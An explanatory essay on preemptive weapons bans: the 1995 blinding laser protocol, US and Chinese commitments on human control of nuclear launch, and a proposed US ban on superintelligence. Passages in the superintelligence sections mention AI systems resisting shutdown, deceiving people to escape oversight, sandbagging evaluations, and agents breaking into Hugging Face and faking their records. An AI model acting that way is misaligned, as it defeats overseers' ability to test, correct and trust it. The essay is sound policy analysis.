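Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and a strong enough beam can permanently blind a person. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction when Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the lasers could do. One meeting compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

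In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was due to buy another, mounted on a rifle, that could blind someone up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer treat the danger as remote.

The United States was the only country to oppose any protocol at the preparatory talks that January. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary, William Perry. On 1 September Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and backed the negotiations. The conference adopted the ban on 13 October.

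The ICRC wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several governments would not accept a ban that didn't specify the weapon, and France and Britain feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face accusations. The final protocol prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, even if that is only one of their combat functions, and forbids countries to transfer them to anyone. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves the victim with less than 20/200 vision with both eyes, so that she cannot read at 20 feet what most people can read at 200.

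This wording leaves out a good deal:

- lasers designed to dazzle people temporarily;
- lasers built for another purpose that happen to blind someone, although armies must take all feasible precautions to avoid this;
- injuries to people looking through binoculars or magnifying gunsights, whose vision is "enhanced";
- developing, making and storing the banned weapons.

Because the ban depends on what a weapon's designers intended, a government could call a blinding laser a device for jamming enemy sensors, which is roughly how the US Army described its rifle laser. A narrowly worded ban had been evaded before. In 1899 governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas, but in April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders instead. The ICRC's broader wording would have prevented a similar evasion with lasers, though fewer governments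 would have accepted it.

The ban took effect on 30 July 1998. The United Nations' page for the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists 109 parties, including the United States and China. The US Army cancelled its rifle laser in the autumn of 1995, and there is no confirmed case since then of an army using a laser designed to blind people permanently. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some Philippine crew members with a laser. China denied it, and the protocol does not prohibit temporary blinding in any case.

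This is a good record, but the protocol doesn't provide for inspections, so nobody knows how many countries keep such weapons. Armies also had fairly little to gain from blinding lasers, since an ordinary bullet would stop the same soldier. The ban probably made it easier to give up a weapon that was useful but not essential.

### Keeping people in the nuclear launch decision

Ted Lieu, who later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced a much narrower bill in April 2023 with Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Don Beyer and Ken Buck. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred the Defense Department from spending money to use an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill defined meaningful human control as human control over the choice of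 targets and the time, place and manner of use.

Congress did not pass the bill, but it adopted softer language in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. A month earlier, Biden and President Xi had made a statement on the subject in Lima.

| Text | Central wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Executive policy, which a later president can replace |
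| The bill of April 2023 | No funds for launch by a system "not subject to meaningful human control" | None; it lapsed in January 2025 |
| Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | A political statement, with no treaty or inspections |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | AI "should not compromise" the "principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Statute, but a statement of policy with no penalty |

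The 2023 bill would have been the most binding, because officials may not spend money that Congress has withheld. Section 1638 will remain law until Congress changes it, but courts can do little to enforce the words "should not". The Lima statement was still worth making, because two rivals publicly committed to the same principle while giving up almost nothing.

A country could follow all these rules about the launch decision and still launch by mistake. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. It had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. If he had passed it on as real, human leaders would still have decided whether to launch, but on false information.

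AI could produce the same kind of error in a more convincing form. How far anyone should trust an alarm depends on how common real attacks and false alarms are:

**chance that an alarm is real = chance of a real attack ÷ (chance of a real attack + chance of a false alarm)**

Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack is one in a thousand, that rises to about 91%. A president who sees only "attack detected, high confidence" cannot tell which figure applies. He may have only a few minutes to decide, because a missile can cross between continents in about half an hour.

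Of the four texts, only the posture review clearly covers this danger, because it applies to actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. However, a new president can drop the review without Congress's approval. A person would also meet its requirement even by approving the computer's assessment without time to check it.

Banning AI from early warning altogether would be a mistake. Computers have processed warning data for decades, and better software might have recognised the sunlight that Soviet satellites mistook for missiles in 1983. A more useful rule would require agreement between two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, and would require officials to tell the president which conclusions came from an AI system. Officials could also test the software on records of past false alarms.

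Other countries could hardly verify any of this. A foreign inspector who examined nuclear command software closely enough to rule out an automatic launch might also learn how to disable it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe how monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating can expose a country to attack.

Leaders have a selfish reason to keep the promise, since few would want a machine that could start a war without them. The main temptation to break it comes from fear that an enemy's first strike will kill them before they can respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could transmit launch orders after the country's leaders were dead, although most accounts say a few duty officers still had to act.

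### What the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets something much harder for an official to recognise than a blinding laser or a nuclear launch. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the ban would cover owning or funding a superintelligent system as well as developing or deploying one. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

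Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI able to "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their announcement, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains".

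The first version might have banned products already on sale, since leading models match people at translation, programming and many written exams. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the first announcement. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning.

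The later definition is better but still gives a court little to measure. It does not specify whether the AI is compared with an average person or the best specialist, which fields count as domains, or whether the AI may use tools. A system could outperform every mathematician and still be unable to run a small shop. Developers and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether that system was superintelligent, and someone could go to prison depending on the answer.

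A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Unlike most bans on a single danger, this definition covers methods of causing harm that nobody has listed. But evaluators cannot safely test that ability as a whole. They would have to test parts of it, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and judge whether those skills together were enough to carry out such a plan. A model that could deceive its evaluators might also deliberately do badly on the tests.

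To avoid waiting for that judgment, the bill also restricts systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* lists them:

- substantially speeding up AI research;
- gaining unauthorised access to protected infrastructure;
- resisting shutdown;
- making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons easier to develop;
- improving itself autonomously;
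- deceiving people to escape oversight.

Evaluators can already test for most of these precursors, so this part of the bill would be easier to enforce and would have a much more immediate effect. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and some of them faked their own records, so the models behind them might already qualify. If a small amount of help with AI research or chemistry were enough, most leading models might qualify too. In the early years, regulators would probably argue mostly about existing products, although the bill's sponsors present it mainly as a ban on a future technology. Regulators would need to set a threshold for each precursor, as California would for its proposed limits on AI that designs its successors.

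### The pause and what would end it

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, the same figure the EU uses to presume systemic risk. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Teknofilo reports an exception for removing precursor capabilities or disabling a system. A developer could therefore retrain a model to remove a hacking skill, but apparently not to correct ordinary errors in its medical advice.

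The department needs to adjust the threshold every year because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If the amount needed for a particular ability halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need less than 10²⁵ in about three years and four months. If the threshold stayed the same, companies could then build an equally capable model that the pause would not cover.

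The pause has no end date. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly the government built the agency, not on evidence that anyone can control the systems. A president could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. EU countries were more than a year late in appointing some of their AI regulators, so even a government that supported the law might be slow.

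Researchers who called for a superintelligence ban in 2025 proposed a different condition, which Sanders quoted in the findings of an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). They wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached consensus, but the condition at least concerns safety. The ban in the Sanders-Casar bill is permanent, so a future Congress would have to repeal it even if researchers found a way to build superintelligence safely.

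The data-centre bill, from March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. It would be much easier to enforce, because inspectors can see whether a company is building one. But it would leave existing data centres running and block new ones that had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

### Enforcement and penalties

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill therefore includes a kill switch,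 but if officials had to use it on a working superintelligence, the ban would already have failed.

Decision-makers at authorised companies, and people outside those companies, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Other staff could be banned from the industry for ten years, though whistleblowers might be exempt. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Sanders and Casar call this the "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

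Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, so a prosecutor can show how close someone came to building a bomb. The bill has no comparable measure of how close a model is to superintelligence, because none exists. Long prison terms might therefore deter lawful research as well as dangerous research, since a cautious manager who could not tell where the legal limit was would stay far from it. The recklessness requirement reduces this risk, because an honest mistake would not be enough for a conviction.

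### The argument over a national ban

Sanders argues that if AI leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar says that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Some employees of AI companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) cites Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

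President Trump, by contrast, told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He has also ordered his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. A statute banning superintelligence would then be confusing to administer, because the government would be using nearly the same term for all AI. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, while critics of the bill fear that a slowdown would make the United States less competitive.

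Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the risk but did not endorse the ban, calling instead for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to agree to an enforceable, verifiable deal. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and use export controls to support them, but the domestic pause would not depend on other countries signing.

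A serious objection to a domestic pause is that if only American companies stopped, a developer elsewhere could catch up and build the same system with less oversight. A pause would still restrict the companies behind the best-documented incidents of 2026 and give Congress time to write better rules. How useful that time would be depends on how far behind foreign developers are and whether they would also slow down. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which seems more achievable than a shared definition of superintelligence.

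The bill was still in committee when Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. Yassamin Ansari, one of its original House sponsors, said the next day that a pause and a ban should be at the top of the party's agenda. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in January. Even if it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### When a preemptive ban holds

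Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that the success of arms control depends on whether countries want a ban and can make it work. Countries are more willing to give up a weapon with little military value. A ban is easier to keep if everyone can tell what it forbids, few countries need to cooperate, and each can check on the others. The same features help compare the three cases, although the Sanders-Casar bill would regulate companies in one country.

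| Feature | Blinding lasers | AI and nuclear launch | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear object | Fairly, but it depends on the designers' purpose | Yes for the launch decision, much less for warning and advice | No, though precursors and large training runs are clearer |
| Few actors | No, many armies could buy a portable laser | Yes, nine countries have nuclear weapons | A few leading developers now, probably more as costs fall |
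| Means of checking | No inspections, though victims might reveal its use | Almost none from outside | Possible for large data centres, poor for a model's abilities |
| Small benefit from breaking the rule | Yes, because other weapons do the same job | Usually, unless leaders fear a first strike | No, if its developers are right about its value |

The laser ban has lasted even though it has no inspections and is not limited to a few countries. This suggests that a ban can last under these conditions when countries gain little by cheating. Countries would have a stronger incentive to cheat on the superintelligence ban. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a government that believes this has a strong reason to cheat and to suspect its rivals of cheating. A superintelligence ban would therefore need strong inspections.

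An older ban failed under similar pressure. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or similar new inventions. Aircraft soon became far more useful, several leading military powers refused to join a renewal in 1907, and both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War.

These few cases can't establish a general rule. Only the laser ban has a long record that outsiders can partly observe, and even its effect is hard to separate from that of armies' limited interest in the weapon. The nuclear commitments are recent and nearly impossible to check, while the superintelligence ban is only a proposal. Scholars also know more about bans that governments adopted than about bans they considered and dropped, which may make bans look more successful than they are.

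Still, the comparison suggests that to enforce a ban on something that does not yet exist, a government would have to forbid the steps that lead to it, such as training runs above a set size or AI systems designing their successors without human approval. Inspectors could check computing records and test for specific abilities without first agreeing on what superintelligence is. A company that announced it was building superintelligence would be easy to stop because its plans would be evidence, but a small team that secretly reached the same abilities with less computing power could stay outside the ban until others noticed what its system did.
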